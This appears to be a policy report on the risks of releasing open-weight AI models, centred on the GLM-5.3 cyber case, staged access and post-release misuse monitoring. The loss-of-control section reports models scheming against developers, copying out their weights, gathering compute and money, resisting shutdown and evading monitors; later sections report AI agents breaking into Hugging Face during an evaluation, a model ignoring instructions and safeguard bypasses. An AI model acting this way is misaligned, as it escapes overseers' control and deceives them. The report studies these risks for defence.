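The rules for the yellow zone differ most from those for hosted models. In the earlier general framework, a developer could deploy a yellow model with identity checks, filters on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where customers used it. An open-weight developer loses all three on publication, so a yellow rating mostly means that the developer should not yet release the weights publicly. If a model is found to be red after publication, the developer must depend on hosting platforms, defenders and other outsiders to limit the damage.

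Concordia AI and Z.ai offer GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners evaluated it first, broader access followed, and Z.ai published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations. The framework does not specify which zone the model was in or what result would have stopped publication, a significant omission for a model with such strong hacking skills. Z.ai may have judged that defenders were ready, but outsiders cannot check this.

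### An illustration of what irreversibility costs

The case for caution is easier to judge with numbers, although the ones here are invented. Suppose that a model might have a serious hazard that its developer's tests missed. Let p be the probability that the hazard exists and h the harm it causes each month. The developer of a hosted model withdraws it after w months. Published weights keep causing harm for L months, until the model no longer matters because better ones have replaced it or defenders have fixed the weaknesses it exploits. The expected harm is then

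hosted model: p · h · w

published weights: p · h · L.

Suppose the probability of missing a hazard (p) is 5%, and a missed hazard causes 10 units of harm a month (h). If the harm lasts one month for a hosted model (w) and 24 months for published weights (L), the expected harm is 0.5 units for the hosted model and 12 units for the published weights. The expected harm from publication is L/w, or 24, times as high, whatever the values of p and h. To match the hosted model's expected harm, the developer would have to reduce the probability of missing a hazard from 5% to about 0.2% before publishing the weights. This illustrates the argument for lower thresholds.

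The advantage of hosting depends on how soon the developer notices the hazard. If that took a year, w would be 12 and the hosted model would do half as much expected harm as the published one. The calculation suits harms that build up steadily, such as fraud, better than a single catastrophe, because withdrawing a model after a month achieves little if an attacker needed it for only a week.

Withdrawing a model also ends whatever good it was doing. If the model produces b units of benefit a month, the ability to withdraw it is worth p · (h − b) · (L − w). With a monthly benefit of 2 units and the other figures unchanged, this is 9.2 units. A developer should give up this option and publish the weights if openness brings over 9.2 units more benefit than hosting would.

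The calculation so far assumes that attackers have no comparable model. If they could already cause a share s of the same harm with public weights, the new release adds only p · h · L · (1 − s). If another developer would have published an equivalent model anyway, the added harm also stops growing at that point.

| Situation | Months of added harm | Share of the harm that is new | Expected added harm |
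|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, withdrawn after a month | 1 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Published weights, nothing comparable available | 24 | 100% | 12 |
| Published weights, another developer would have released an equivalent after six months | 6 | 100% | 3 |
| Published weights, existing models already allow 90% of the harm | 24 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Published weights, existing models allow all of it | 24 | 0% | 0 |

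AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattack skills, which is close to the six-month case. If a leading company published the weights of its best model, it could not undo the release, but attackers might have gained a comparable model within half a year anyway. Those early months could still be unusually harmful because defenders would have had the least time to prepare.

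### The argument from marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to assess it. An analyst first describes the attack and the attacker, then establishes how serious the risk is without open models and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

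They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those studies had not shown that open models increased the dangers, though the dangers themselves could still be large. For example, a model that explains something about a pathogen adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

The method can also show that openness does considerable harm. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop long before generative AI, but Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models had made the problem much worse. Non-experts could use fine-tuned versions to make images of specific people, the models ran on an ordinary laptop or a phone, and their safeguards were easy to bypass. Several real cases had already occurred.

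Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about software that automatically finds security flaws. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no known case of criminals successfully using open models for this purpose. But the conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox fixes into attacks before users receive the fixes, which puts both assumptions in doubt. The same method might give a different answer today, as Kapoor and colleagues expected would happen when models improved.

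Thinking Machines Lab relied on marginal risk when it decided to publish Inkling. It argued that people could already download models at least as capable in the dangerous areas it had tested, so defenders were already dealing with the threat. The company accepts that it will need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

The result of such a comparison depends heavily on the baseline. Zhang notes that developers need a shared picture of what would happen without the release, which is often hard to establish. Someone banned from closed services may gain a lot from an open model that is no better than the closed ones. The same model would add little for an attacker who already has a similar one on a private server.

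### When small increases add up

If every developer is willing to publish a model up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, each release can raise the baseline for the next. After ten releases at that limit, the most dangerous public model is 63% more dangerous than at the start, even though no developer exceeded the limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Concordia AI and Z.ai all warn about this kind of accumulation.

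Competition makes the problem worse, because the least careful developer can set the baseline against which others judge the risk of their own releases. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can do minimal evaluation and publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. The more careful company can then reasonably say that publishing its own model would add little risk.

Defenders of the marginal-risk test can reply that withholding the second model would not remove the first. If the two are truly equivalent, withholding the second gives up its benefits and prevents almost no harm. But models are rarely equivalent in every respect. The second may be cheaper to run or easier to adapt, and it will remain available if hosting platforms remove the first.

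Another reply is that defences improve along with the models. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to allow for new defences, and the resilience dimension in the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework serves the same purpose. But while society might have time to adapt to ten small steps spread over ten years, it probably would not if all ten came in a single year. A developer using the marginal-risk test would judge the two cases alike unless it also considered speed.

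The most practical answer is to keep a fixed limit alongside the comparison with other open models. OpenAI used both for gpt-oss, with its High threshold as the fixed limit. A developer could also compare every new model with those available on a fixed date, to keep the total increase visible. Concordia AI and Z.ai ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change their thresholds.

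A fixed limit does not settle what a company should do after a competitor has crossed it. Holding back would still avoid adding a second dangerous model, but would achieve less than before. Someone has to act for the whole industry, and Zhang finds no clear mechanism for this. Government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restrictions on publishing frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but have not said when those restrictions would apply.

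### What company frameworks allow

Most company frameworks require strong protection against the theft of a dangerous model's weights, which seems to rule out releasing them. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, makes an exception by allowing less security than the company normally recommends if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

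The exception can apply even to a model that has reached one of Google's critical capability levels, but only if Google finds the residual risk from misuse acceptable. It includes no test for weighing the benefits against the risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, considers the update an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

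Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also from April 2026, is more specific. It treats open release as a separate kind of deployment and requires an updated risk report before a model moves from closed to open. Before publishing weights, Meta trains the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. When judging whether the safeguards are strong enough, Meta also has to assume that attackers can continue training the model.

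Meta first tests a model's cybersecurity risk with simple hacking challenges. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. If the model does better, Meta runs harder tests. Meta would rate a model as high-risk if, for example, it broke through a realistic company network without setting off an alarm, or produced a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks come close to the last example, although the model started from published fixes instead of finding the flaws itself.

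Meta's instruction for high-risk models looks more permissive than it was. The instruction used to be "Do not release" and is now "Deploy with mitigations", provided that the mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The change should matter mainly for hosted models, because people who have a model's weights can fine-tune its safeguards away. If Meta seriously tests safeguards against this, a high-risk model is unlikely to qualify for open release with current methods.

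In the biology section, Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or answers safely in at least 80% of tests on a biological weapons benchmark, and in at least 40% under typical attacks. A hosted model that met this standard might be reasonably safe with other controls around it. But these results would provide very little evidence that published weights are safe unless the attacks included fine-tuning.

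According to *Beyond the Binary*, Meta released its most advanced open-weight series in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework. It now commits to publishing a report for every frontier model it releases, open or closed. In August 2026 it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model that can run on a high-end laptop, and Verdict reported that Meta had assessed the model for open release in all relevant categories.

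The more advanced Muse Spark will be a harder test. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reports that Meta planned to release the weights of one version. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk make the final decision, and they work for a company that has publicly committed to openness. Fortune (2026) quotes an essay in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for removing hurdles that make it harder for American open models to compete.

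OpenAI (2026) said in May that its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, Constantin reported, the company was rewriting the framework. The gpt-oss release is still the clearest guide to how OpenAI has applied its thresholds to open weights.

OpenAI and Google both take competitors' releases into account in their safety decisions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall risk does not increase. Google considers whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public and, if so, regards the added risk as probably low. These provisions are sensible for a single decision, but over repeated decisions they let the baseline risk rise unless the companies also keep a limit that does not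 depend on competitors.

Thinking Machines Lab's simpler rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify the next step or what change in a model's capabilities should stop the process, but it plans to publish more detailed criteria, including conditions for stopping.

### Whether to leave out loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system and have no realistic way to regain that ability. Concordia AI and Z.ai leave this danger out of their analysis of how open release changes risk because they have seen no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

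Other developers partly share this view. Meta expects attackers to use both hosted and open models for cyberattacks and weapons, but thinks loss of control may be about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including internal use. A model could scheme against its developer before anyone outside the company has access to it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation that OpenAI was running. Closed-weight developers also have the most capable models, so they will probably encounter new forms of this problem first.

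But the risk depends on more than the probability of losing control. In the earlier illustration, publishing the weights left p unchanged and still multiplied the expected harm by 24, because the developer could not withdraw the model. Likewise, if a published model is found to be deceiving people, nobody can turn off every copy, as a company could if it hosted the model itself.

Some warning signs also work differently for open models. Meta is studying cases in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure system, or obtains computers and money to keep itself running. A model whose weights are already public would not need to copy them out, so it would face one less obstacle. Meta's current thresholds also cover losing the ability to monitor a model in operation, and people who run downloaded weights may not monitor the model at all.

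Fine-tuning adds a further uncertainty. Meta gives a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of whether a model is honest under pressure, as one example of an acceptable result. The developer can check this for the version it publishes, but not for the thousands that others may make. Someone could also train a model to resist being shut down, as an experiment or to cause harm.

The framework is not entirely consistent about the exclusion. Its red lines come from the earlier general framework and include loss of control, so a model that crossed one should not be published. Under the framework, developers should also disclose how they monitor a model's internal reasoning, because a model might hide harmful intentions behind acceptable answers. A developer following the framework would therefore have to test for loss of control without guidance on how publishing the weights affects that risk.

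There is little evidence that opening the weights makes a model more likely to escape control, so Concordia AI and Z.ai have some reason for their position. But it is odd for them to wait for proof here, since they accept elsewhere that an irreversible release calls for a wider margin of safety. Developers can test for this risk before the dispute is settled. Thinking Machines Lab had Apollo Research test Inkling for scheming and sabotage before publishing it, and the tests found no meaningful increase in risk over existing open-weight models. Because the tests again compared the model with those already public, each model in a series could pass while being slightly better at evading oversight than the last.

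## Staged access before the weights are published

Waiting before an irreversible release helps only if the developer or outside defenders use the time. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and can stop if it finds a problem. In his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) describes openness as a spectrum, an idea he takes from a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman.

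| Stage | What outsiders get | What the developer can learn | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | A few chosen people use the model on the developer's servers, sometimes with fewer safeguards. | How much experts can do with the model, and which safeguards fail | Change the model or cancel the release |
| Monitored service | Anyone who signs up can send requests. | What ordinary users do, including things nobody predicted | Filter requests, ban users, replace or withdraw the model |
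| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers send examples, and the developer trains and runs a private version for them. | How people want to adapt the model, and whether its safeguards survive | Reject the examples, test the result, delete the version |
| Gated download | Approved applicants receive the files. | Who received the weights, and whatever they choose to report | Turn applicants down, or sue those who break the licence |
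| Public weights | Anyone can download, copy and modify the files. | What other people publish or pass on | Publish a better version and ask people to switch |

The developer loses most of its control at the gated download stage, when the first file leaves its servers. After that, it cannot filter or log requests, or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights openly, it also cannot choose who gets them.

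### What a developer learns at each stage

A small group of testers can miss rare problems. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations. Testers who hold 500 conversations have about a 5% chance of seeing even one such answer. A public service that handles a million conversations would produce about 100 of them, although the developer would still have to notice them.

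Hosted fine-tuning is the form of staged access that most resembles open release, because customers change the weights while the developer monitors the process. If a customer's harmless training examples weaken the model's refusals, the developer can find out and improve the safeguards before publishing the weights.

Deliberate attackers are harder to study through staged access. Saxe (2026), who previously led AI security work at Meta, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams will monitor and block them. If he is right, a few months of little misuse on a monitored service are weak evidence of what capable criminals will do with the weights. The developer has to test the model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

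Thinking Machines Lab points out that defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but each expansion of access also gives more people a chance to misuse them. It suggests monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and vetting of defenders as intermediate steps, and says these must happen quickly or what defenders learn will be out of date.

### Why one copy defeats a gated download

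Hosting platforms let a developer require people to apply before they can download a model's files. The developer can turn away people it does not trust, but it cannot stop an approved applicant from sharing the files. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download a complete copy.

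The risk grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of n recipients independently has a probability q of leaking the files, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1%, the risk of a leak is 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200. The true value of q is unknown, and it includes leaks caused by carelessness or by break-ins to recipients' computers. But if thousands of people get access, the weights will probably leak even if nearly all of them are trustworthy.

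A developer can trace leaks by marking each recipient's copy. The French company Mistral did this with a model it shared with early customers. In January 2024, an employee of one of those customers put a copy online, and Mistral confirmed its source. Tracing may discourage further leaks, but it cannot undo one that has already happened.

Gating can still be worthwhile for a model that would do limited harm if it leaked. It keeps out casual users for a while and gives the developer a list of people to warn about a fault. If a model is too dangerous to publish, the developer should let partners use it through a hosted service and keep the weight files.

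### Security against theft, before and after release

A thief who copies a model's weights before they are published can skip all the remaining stages of access. The developer also loses the choice of when to publish, and defenders may not know that their time to prepare has ended. Open-weight developers therefore need good security before release, even if they intend to publish the same weights a month later.

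Once the weights are published, nobody needs to steal them, but the developer still has to protect the official download from tampering. An intruder who replaced it with an altered version could reach everyone who trusted it. Publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, lets users check that their copy is genuine.

Developers still need to protect their unreleased versions from theft. In testing gpt-oss, OpenAI produced a version that did not refuse requests and had extra training in biology, which made it more useful to an attacker than the published one. A developer using GRAM, which collects sensitive knowledge in removable blocks, would also need to guard the complete model with those blocks still in place.

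GLM-5.3 shows how much an unreleased version can add to a public one. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's model card, says the new model has the same base and that all its improvements came from post-training, the training that follows the main phase. In an assessment completed on 8 July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Five weeks later, Z.ai had a version that scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of building attacks. A thief could have got this improvement by copying the new weights, and a rival with similar methods could perhaps have produced it from the public weights. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would have needed training of this quality to reveal the potential improvement.

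### Split models and locked hardware

Split deployment might let a developer distribute part of a model's benefits without giving up all control. The developer publishes some of the model's layers and keeps the others on its own servers. The user's computer runs the published layers, sends the intermediate values to the developer, and receives the results of the missing layers. The published layers do not work alone, so the developer can ban a user or stop the service.

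The model runs slowly when the developer keeps some of its layers on a server, because it writes one token at a time and each token requires an exchange with that server. If an exchange takes a twentieth of a second, the exchanges add 50 seconds to a 1,000-token answer. The model also cannot run offline, and the intermediate values sent to the server may reveal what the user wrote, so a hospital would lose much of the privacy it wanted from open weights. An attacker can record the inputs and outputs of the missing layers, then train replacements. If the developer keeps only a few layers, this should be far cheaper than training a whole model. Keeping more layers makes the attack harder but leaves less for others to study and adapt.

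With hardware locking, the developer encrypts the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them, inside a protected area of memory. These chips could block a modified model or one without its content filter. People with other chips could not use the model, and researchers could not freely inspect the weights.

An attacker who owns the chip can also take as long as necessary to break the protection. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access, which a cloud company can prevent more easily than a developer whose customers own the machines. An attacker who extracted the weights even once would have an ordinary file that anyone could copy. Hardware locking therefore looks more useful for protecting unreleased weights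 in a guarded data centre than for protecting weights distributed to strangers.

### Z.ai's limited release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. At first, only selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. KrASIA reported that verified users would also get access to the most sensitive functions under a "trusted access" programme.

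According to the model card, this ability "developed faster than we expected", but it was at least partly deliberate. Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise.

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and several other Chinese security companies. Together they used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. baeke.info (2026) adds that 1,097 of the flaws had medium or high severity and that the oldest dated from 1981. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

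Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding known flaws, scoring 84.5% on the CyberGym test against 83.8% for Mythos 5. It was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks, completing 130 tasks in six hours against 247 for Mythos 5.

A researcher at Concordia AI, which later wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, welcomed the delay. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the researcher called it the first case they knew of in which a Chinese lab publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds. Z.ai said it had added three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training would automatically come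 with the weights.

After the two weeks of evaluation, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for finding and exploiting flaws.

### How outsiders assessed the published model

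Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, in an assessment published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. One of CAISI's tests was ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model writes attack code, and the test program runs the code and awards up to 16 points for how much control it achieves. Several organisations have used the same test.

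| Model | Who reported the score | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 3.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 5.22 |
| GLM-5.3, first settings | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.3, corrected settings | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 8.34 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 8.70 |
| GLM-5.3, best of three attempts at each flaw | CAISI | about 9.8 |
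| Mythos 5 | Z.ai | 12.5 |

*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a news report from Japan's 日本時事新聞, explains the surprising score of 0.61. In 32 of the 41 tasks, the model never submitted code for scoring. The institute then changed three settings for handling the model's earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. A developer that trusted the first result could have published the model believing it was nearly harmless.

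With the corrected settings, GLM-5.3 could run code of its choice in seven of the 41 tasks, and GLM-5.2 in none. The whole set cost an estimated $679 in usage fees. But V8 was running alone, without the rest of the browser's defences, and GLM-5.3 might have seen some of these flaws in its training data.

Anthropic's assessment followed on 29 September. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, the difference could easily be chance. The gap looks wider on ExploitBench, where Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could run its own code in 21 of the 41 cases, across two versions of the test. The Japanese institute gave GLM-5.3 only one attempt at each flaw, so its seven successes probably understate what the model could do with more attempts.

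In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Even much stronger safeguards would have given limited protection, since anyone with the weights could fine-tune the refusals away.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reported its results for GLM-5.3 in late October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In one type of successful attack, it used its access to an application to reach internal services.

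In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code memorized from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. When they explicitly told the model not to reproduce memorized code, it repeatedly did so. High scores for finding known flaws may therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3, or a closed model with the same tendency, would do on unfamiliar software. Memorization cannot explain all the results, since the security partners found flaws that nobody had previously reported.

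### What two weeks gave defenders

The partners' 2,436 discoveries are the clearest benefit of the limited release. The total was public within two days of the announcement, so the partners must have done most of the work before the two-week delay. Private access for defenders helped, but it is much less clear that the delay did.

Around the time of the announcement, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the flaws and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, according to baeke.info. Secrecy is normal while software makers prepare fixes, but these figures don't show how many flaws had been fixed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix them. Few makers could have dealt with a large batch of reports in two weeks, and their customers would then have had to install the updates. An engineer writing on jyn.dev considers installing updates the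 hard part, now that AI can find and repair flaws faster than people can.

Z.ai also meant to use the delay to strengthen the model's safeguards. The tests by Anthropic and Irregular suggest that this achieved little, although neither company had an earlier version for comparison.

Defenders got much more time from the gap between closed and open models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 129 days before GLM-5.3, and two more weeks lengthened that period by about a tenth. The vetted organisations in Anthropic's programme could use the whole period, while defenders outside both groups of partners had to rely on other people's fixes.

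A delay this short can still be useful if defenders know how to use it. A software maker that has finished a fix can release it sooner, and a company can postpone other work to install updates. Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, because keeping such models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". On that view, the length of the delay matters less than how many systems are safer by the end.

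### Nathan Lambert's reply

On 6 October, over a month after Z.ai published the weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects* and supports open models, also argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, security incidents would have increased but the world would have been "more or less fine".

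His argument counts strongly against predictions of an immediate disaster. If GLM-5.3 had let criminals disable hospitals and banks across several countries, people would have noticed even without knowing which model was responsible. Lambert cites the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

The lack of attributed attacks is much weaker evidence against smaller or quieter harm. A victim may find malicious code on a server but usually cannot tell whether a person, GLM-5.3 or another model wrote it. Z.ai also has no logs from downloaded copies. Some attackers will have spent the first month preparing, and companies often take more than a month to discover a break-in.

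Suppose, for illustration, that investigators would publicly trace 5% of serious attacks to the model within the first month. The chance that none would be traced is 60% (0.95¹⁰) for ten attacks and 0.6% for 100. The lack of public attributions would then make 100 serious attacks very unlikely, but it would be compatible with ten. If investigators traced only 1%, there would be a 37% chance that none of 100 attacks was traced.

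Governments that made cyber weapons from open models would be especially hard to detect, because they would have strong reasons to keep the work secret. ChinaTalk introduces an interview with Saxe on how states will further train models such as GLM and Kimi for this purpose. Saxe also thinks that AI has so far favoured defenders, which would be another explanation for the quiet month.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical flaws later in October that people were calling "Black October". The flaws affected widely used software, including PHP and GitLab. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars, and emergency response teams were under strain. Lambert does not attribute any of these events to GLM-5.3. Defenders using AI to look for flaws can also increase the number reported, and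 he notes that cryptocurrency companies were suffering large thefts long before this.

There is some evidence that attackers use open-weight models. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reports that intruders installed one in a cloud system they had taken over. One of the Firefox attacks that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 was a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer. Lambert replies that a real attacker would also have to get people to visit the page, and that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack.

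By 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by his earlier article but was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" is too mild a word for a period of expensive repairs for anyone who had not expected it. This seems fair, because GLM-5.3 did not cause a visible catastrophe in its first two months, but nobody can yet say how much it contributed to the attacks that did happen.

### Who gains from openness, restriction and delay

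Z.ai's investors had good reason to want an impressive open model. By late June, the company's shares had risen more than 2,000% since their listing in January, partly because of GLM-5.2, though they fell 3.6% on the day the company announced GLM-5.3. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models that compete with Z.ai's. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with strong cyber skills. jyn.dev acknowledges Anthropic's financial motive for discouraging open models but agrees with the company in this case. Saxe, who favours wide access for defenders, has co-founded a security company.

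These interests matter more for the conclusions each company draws than for the measurements of capability. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score is close to those from the American and Japanese governments. But Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 was easy to misuse supports its case for restricted access, while Z.ai can present the same skills as a cheap way for defenders to find flaws.

A delay can also be profitable, because only the developer can sell access to the model until the weights are public. After that, any hosting company can undercut it. Florian Brand, who studies AI evaluations, told Lambert in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026) that developers increasingly keep access exclusive for a few weeks before releasing weights. Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, for about two weeks.

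Outsiders could more easily tell a safety delay from a commercial one if the developer published the conditions for ending the delay. Z.ai could have promised to wait until software makers had fixed a stated share of the 1,097 more serious flaws, with a limit on how long any one flaw could hold up the release. Instead, it announced a two-week delay before it knew how long the repairs would take.

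## Misuse monitoring and content filters after release

Developers of hosted models monitor for misuse after launch because tests cannot cover everything people will try. Whether anyone can do the same for an open-weight model depends mostly on who operates the computer it runs on.

### How a hosted service catches misuse

A customer of a closed-weight model has to open an account, and the developer may ask for proof of identity before unlocking sensitive functions. Classifiers, such as guard models, then screen each request and answer. The developer also keeps records so that software can search for patterns across conversations, such as one person splitting a forbidden task among ten accounts. Employees review the most suspicious cases and can ban the people behind them.

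These checks work much better together than separately. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 10 million requests are malicious, and that a classifier flags 95% of malicious requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. It will flag 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct. But if five people sent those 100 malicious requests, 20 each, each person would collect about 19 flags. A customer who sends 20 harmless requests has roughly one chance in a million of collecting three or more. In practice, false alarms would be less evenly spread, since a virology student might set off the filter every day, so a person should review the case before the company closes an account.

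Monitoring is difficult even for a company with a complete record of its traffic. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the problems from 87 papers and from three workshops with more than 200 participants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, published the report in March as NIST AI 800-4. It covers six kinds of monitoring, which check whether a system works as intended, stays available, serves its users well, resists attack and misuse, follows the rules, and benefits society.

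Participants told CAISI that there were no agreed standards for what to measure, that qualified staff were hard to find, and that monitoring could invade people's privacy. One said that many organisations do not check for breaches of their terms of service, even though people can fine-tune models to make child sexual abuse material. Rao and colleagues note that Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to study how people use its models, cannot definitively identify a user's intent. NIST AI 800-4 lists these problems but does not measure how common they are, and its literature search ended in June 2025.

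### Who can monitor an open-weight model

An open-weight developer can run all of these checks on its own hosted service. It can also monitor use by its own staff and AI agents, which often begins before anyone else has access to the model. Other companies that host the weights can choose to do the same for their customers. When someone runs the weights on private hardware, no outsider sees the requests.

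| Check | Developer's own service | Another company's service | Private hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The developer can require them. | The host can require them, but a rejected customer can try another host. | Nobody stands between the user and the model. |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer can apply them to everyone. | The host decides whether to have them. | They work only while the operator leaves them on. |
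| Pattern detection | It covers every account on the service. | It covers only that host's customers. | There is no shared record to search. |
| Human review | Staff can read suspicious conversations. | Staff can do so if the host's privacy promises allow it. | Only the operator can read them. |
| Bans | They end access to the service. | They end access to one host. | There is no account to close. |

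A filter restrains a user only if someone else controls the machine running the model. A bank that runs GLM-5.2 in its own data centre can log and filter what its employees ask. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access control, logging, monitoring and policy enforcement among the jobs such an organisation must do itself. A criminal who runs the model at home is both operator and user, and has no reason to do any of these jobs.

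Misuse can damage a commercial host's reputation, but filters cost money and block some legitimate requests, and customers can move to a competitor that doesn't use them. Each host also sees only its own traffic. In the earlier example, a person who sent one malicious request to each of 20 hosts would collect at most one flag at each, which would look like a false alarm. Hosts could pool their records, but these may contain personal data that they cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

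There seem to be no reliable figures on how open-weight use divides among the three settings. Download counts are a poor substitute because one of gpt-oss-120b's three million monthly downloads might be an automated test, while another might supply a service with a million customers. Developers depend on other companies to monitor use and share what they find, but a review of developers' transparency that Rao and colleagues cite found such sharing lacking.

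The largest open models need expensive servers, so most ordinary use of them probably goes through hosts, and checks there could catch a lot of casual misuse. Smaller models such as Meta's Muse Glimmer can run on a laptop without a host. Even with an exact figure for ordinary use, we would know little about serious attackers, who have the most reason to avoid a monitored service and can rent a server by the hour. The rental company may know who the customer is, but it does not normally read what the customer's software is doing. One of CAISI's workshop participants said that open-weight models are harder to monitor and impossible to retract.

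### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

Models of similar ability can differ greatly in their protection against misuse. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 was therefore far more useful to an attacker who had no way around the refusals, even though Claude would rank as more dangerous on ability alone.

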